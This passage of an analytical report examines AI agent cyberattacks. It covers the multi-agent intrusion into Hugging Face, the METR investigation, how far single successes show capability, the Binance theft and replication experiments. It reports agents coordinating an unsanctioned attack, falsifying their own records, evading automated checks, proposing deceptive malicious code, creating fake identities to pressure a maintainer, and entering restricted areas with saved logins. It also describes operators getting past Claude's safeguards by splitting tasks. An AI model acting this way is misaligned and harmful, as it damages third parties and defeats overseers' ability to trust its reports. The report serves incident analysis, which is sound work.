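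The investigators' data improved a great deal between visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could not trace most of the messages about the attack to any agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had provided contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

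If the investigators had stopped after two visits, they would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity. They first learned on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead.

They also repeated the tracing test on that visit. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent. They concluded that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the records covered slightly more than 90% of that activity.

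Some agents altered parts of their own records, so investigators need to check transcripts against evidence the agents could not alter. Hugging Face's server logs can provide that evidence for the attack itself, but nearly all the evidence of what the agents wrote and thought while planning it comes from OpenAI.

### How reliable are the findings?

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's filters blocked some of this work at first, but OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. Other companies' filters had similarly blocked Hugging Face's own investigation.

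Sol made mistakes that took some time to find. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. When it summarised a change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues never caught Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They point out that Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and might have done so again when analysing the agents' transcripts.

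Their main numbers, about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, are still fairly reliable. The first is more reliable because a simple text search could identify most of the agents that used the board.

The second figure comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts. It includes both agents that attacked Hugging Face directly and agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching the internet for leaked credentials, so some of the 700 may never have touched Hugging Face's servers. But even an error of a hundred would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

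The study's negative findings are less certain. Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that had thought about warning a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. It also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, although the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks. Both kinds of reasoning may be more common than these results suggest, because the investigators already knew that Sol had missed some of the falsified records.

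### How independent was the investigation?

METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They needed the credits to analyse OpenAI's data, so the gift probably gave them little reason to favour the company. Their need for future access is a bigger concern. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

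OpenAI had the right to remove any information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' chains of thought more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

The authors state at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This helps protect against quiet censorship, because they could have said so if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. Readers still cannot judge the missing material for themselves.

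A reader commenting on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and argued that lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents if companies do not offer it voluntarily.

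METR has made a more modest proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But if the system were voluntary, each company could still decide which incidents were serious enough to investigate further. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

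## How far does one successful attack measure a model's capability?

A successful attack shows that a model could carry it out at least once, with a particular harness, computing budget and target. This sets a minimum for what the model can do under those conditions, but does not show how often it would succeed again or how much more it could do.

When agents break into a company, their success shows only that the model, the harness, the computing budget, whatever the agents learned from one another and the company's weaknesses were together enough. The model might not be able to break into a similar company without the same help, since the harness may have supplied much of the hacking skill, as the programs inside Incalmo did, or the company may have left a working password in a public file. Showing that the model usually succeeds requires counting its failures too, and a claim about other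 models needs evidence from those models.

Anthropic wrote that the GTG-1002 espionage campaign "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". This went further than its evidence, which came from one campaign and showed only how the attackers used Claude. The claim has held up fairly well, since the October 2026 campaign against online shops ran partly on DeepSeek's models.

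A successful attack also doesn't show the most a model can do. Attackers stop when they have what they want or when someone locks them out, and an easy target doesn't require the model's full capability.

### One success among 700 agents

The more agents try an attack, the weaker one success is as evidence of each agent's capability. If n agents work independently and each has probability p of breaking in, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each had a 0.5% chance of getting in, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰), even though a single agent would fail 199 times out of 200 on average.

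The formula can also be used to estimate an agent's chance of success from its results. If one agent makes one attempt and succeeds, its chance was probably above 5%, because a lower chance would produce a success less than one time in twenty. If at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds, the same standard shows only that each agent's chance was above 0.007%. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's hardest test network in 12 runs out of 12, which by the same standard puts its chance there above 78%. A well-documented break-in can therefore be much weaker evidence of a model's reliability than a dozen test runs.

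The 97% is only an illustration because the July agents were not independent. Agents that reused a method from the message board had a far easier task than the agent that found it, and hundreds joined because the attack was already working. Since the 700 includes agents that joined because of the breakthrough, it is not the number of attempts that led to it.

The agents also divided the work, with one finding credentials and others using them, so a lone agent may have been much less likely to complete the whole attack than any single step.

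Sharing can make a group more successful than the formula predicts, since each agent's chance rises as others report progress. But copies of the same model may also miss the same things. If all 700 agents succeed or fail together, their chance of success is the same as one agent's, 0.5%.

A few of the successes seem to have been separate. According to OpenAI, two agents independently took control of the machines hosting their test environments on 9 July. Two separate successes are better evidence of the model's capability than hundreds of agents reusing one method. OpenAI mentions "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" without saying how many, so the success rate is unknown.

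### A success rate for GTG-1002

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets. If a handful means four, the success rate was 13%. With so few targets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 5% to 30%. Three successes would instead give a rate of 10%, and five would give 17%.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from a small sample. Its calculation assumes that the 30 targets were a random sample, but the attackers picked them for their value as sources of intelligence. Large technology companies and government agencies probably have better defences than most organisations, so the same attackers might have succeeded more often against ordinary businesses.

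In the October campaign, agents broke into about 8% of roughly 1,200 shop websites. Chance would shift that figure by less than two percentage points either way, but the rate also depends on which shops the attacker's program selected, and a larger sample would not change that.

Both rates also depend on more than the models' capabilities. A group of skilled operators using Claude achieved the 13% rate against targets they chose, before Anthropic stopped them.

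### Safeguards, budgets and weak targets

The attack is good evidence of what the models could do, but not of what an ordinary customer could get them to do, because the July agents ran without the filters that protect OpenAI's products.

The GTG-1002 campaign may understate what Claude could have done with full information. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators kept it from recognising the attack by giving it small tasks that hid the larger purpose. A model without the whole plan may make worse choices.

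What a success shows about a model also depends on the computing budget. OpenAI set different limits on how much its agents could reason, some far beyond what its products allow, and found that agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. With an ordinary budget, the same model might never have started the attack. The case still shows what the model can do for someone who pays for that much computing, which a government could do more easily than a small-time criminal.

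The result depends just as much on the target. OpenAI concluded that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Hugging Face had some strong defences, but the agents also relied on leaked credentials and a shared account with excessive rights. The result is worrying because many companies have a similar mix of good defences and serious errors, but it does not show how the agents would do against a network without such errors.

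Some attackers seek out weak targets. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who scan the internet for systems whose owners have not installed security fixes. The number of victims in such a campaign depends heavily on how many unpatched systems there are.

### Why damage is a poor measure

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Some commentators treated the theft as a sign of what AI could do before anyone knew how it had happened. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the next day that Eric Schiffer, whom it calls a cybersecurity expert, saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. In the column *AI & LAW*, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) acknowledged that nobody had confirmed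 the attackers used AI, but he thought it very likely because they had breached one of the world's top exchanges.

In Binance's own account, published on 3 November, AI played a much smaller part. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when a member of Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the device, but the incident had exposed who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fake company.

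On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script from one developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the other. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. A script can move money that fast without any AI, and the loss depended on how much the wallets held.

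Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool was new. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal's company developed a system to detect suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the threat of fake interviews. But Binance's timeline supports him, because tampered software, false recruiters and stolen credentials are all older than AI agents.

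Segal's point is about what the attack required, so the attackers may still have used AI, for example to write the malicious code. It is also unclear how much Binance's tool did on 20 October. The tool may have carried out several steps, or the attackers may only have used its access to reach other computers.

The size of the theft is not enough to answer these questions. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea disputes. Hackers linked to the country had been attacking cryptocurrency companies for years before AI agents could run an intrusion. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. The theft may be one success after dozens of failures, and the public cannot tell whether any of those attempts relied on AI.

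Lee's argument from the strength of the target has a similar weakness. Skilled people also break into well-defended companies, so a sophisticated attack is not a reliable sign of AI. Anthropic wrote in September that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

To judge an agent's ability, it is more useful to ask what it had to work out for itself, and how long a skilled person would have needed to do the same, than how much damage it caused. The Binance case did far more damage than the July intrusion, in which the agents reached only five customer datasets, and GPT-6.2 Astra's runs through the UK's test network harmed nobody. Yet the July intrusion and the test runs both show far more about what agents can do than the Binance case does.

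### What real attacks reveal that tests miss

Real incidents can reveal abilities that no tester thought to look for. ExploitGym scores each agent on the flaw it received, so its scores could not have shown that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack another company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat, which testers would be unlikely to set as a task.

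In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, another investigator listed what had surprised her about the incident and called it "absolutely wild". If researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour did not expect this, the existing tests had given them too little warning.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in its tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, though nobody had told it to deceive people. A test that checks only whether an agent can exploit a flaw would not cover such deception. The attempt is clearer evidence of the agent's propensity to deceive than of its capability, because trying to deceive someone takes less skill than succeeding.

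A single success can also disprove a claim that something is impossible. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can break into a major platform without human direction. The International AI Safety Report had said in February that AI systems could not *reliably* carry out long attacks alone, and one success does not disprove that. Better evidence against it came later, when the GPT-6 models completed the UK's hardest range in every run.

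For a platform's defenders, the combination of model, harness and cooperating agents may matter more than the model alone. A real attacker will use a harness and run many agents that share what they find. If such a group gets in 97% of the time, the platform is at risk even if each agent nearly always fails. Real attacks are therefore often a better guide to what a platform has to withstand, while controlled tests are better for comparing models.

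The public record of real attacks is too patchy for such comparisons. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports, listed 289 attacks by 17 November in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. The reports named the model in only 119 cases, and 201 cases had just one independent publisher. The site classifies 25 of the attacks as run by AI on its own. Its editors warn that the counts show what people noticed and reported, which may be quite different from what happened.

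### What a useful report would include

Several researchers have proposed what reports on agent incidents should contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of its tools. They distinguish what belongs in a report from what developers should keep for investigators who request it, which makes sense because logs and chains of thought can contain private or dangerous information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the whole sequence of steps, how much autonomy the agent had, and as much as possible of the text the model was working from.

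These proposals are mainly for explaining why an incident happened. To judge the model's capability, readers also need to know about failures, costs and help from outside the model.

| What the report should give | What readers could judge from it |
|---|---|
| The model and version, and which safeguards were on | Whether an ordinary customer could get the same behaviour |
| The harness, including its instructions and any ready-made attack programs | How much of the skill came from outside the model |
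| The computing budget, per agent and in total | Who could afford to repeat the attack |
| The number of agents and targets, including failures, and how people chose the targets | The success rate, and what kinds of target it applies to |
| What the agents learned from one another, and when | Which successes were separate and which were copies |
| Every human decision, including work done beforehand | How autonomous the operation was |
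| The target's weaknesses and its defenders' mistakes | How difficult the attack was |
| Which results the target's own records confirm | Whether the agents invented any successes |

A company could publish all of this without revealing attack code or explaining a flaw that others haven't fixed yet. The number of failures would often be the most useful part, because no one can calculate a success rate without it.

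### Rerunning an attack in a replica

Even a complete report of an attack describes only one course of events. To find out what the model contributed, researchers would have to recreate the situation and run it many times with one thing changed.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built offline copies of the situations in 96 reported incidents, many of them accidents rather than attacks. For each copy, they also built a control that lacked only the reported cause. Agents on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs on the copies, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs.

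One of the incidents involved an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals. In the replica of that incident, agents used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. The agents ran on models from several developers, which suggests that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. But using a saved login takes little skill, so the result is mostly evidence of how inclined agents are to do this, rather than how capable they are. The researchers also had no access to the companies' logs and had to fill gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions.

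*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) similarly reduces the July intrusion to four steps, builds an environment for each, and runs several models 64 times per step. If a model misbehaved in half of its runs on a step, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The researchers could not run GPT-5.6 Sol on the last two steps because its safeguards blocked the work.

Splitting the attack into steps makes it easier to study but removes some of its difficulty. An agent that starts at the third step does not have to complete the first two or keep track of information from them.

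A fuller experiment would copy the target as it was on the day of the attack, including its flaws and leaked credentials, and keep the copy off the internet. Researchers would first run the original model in its original harness. They would then run another model in the same harness, and the original model in a simple one. Further runs could remove the message board or turn the safeguards back on.

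If the success rate fell sharply with a different model but hardly changed with a different harness, most of the success would be due to the model. If it fell sharply in both cases, the attack depended on the combination of model and harness, and attributing a percentage of the success to each would make little sense.

Such experiments need many runs. Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that a model that does no harm in 15 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 20%, and one that does none in 30 could have a rate as high as about 11%. An agent with a 0.5% chance of success would fail in all 30 runs 86% of the time, so researchers might wrongly conclude that it could not do the attack. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those runs would cost about $21,000 at the roughly $35 per task that GPT-5.5 cost on ExploitGym, and agents with budgets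 as large as those in July could cost far more.

Testing the July agents as a group would take even more resources. They shared their findings, so a rerun with all 700 would count as one trial, and 30 trials would take 21,000 agents.
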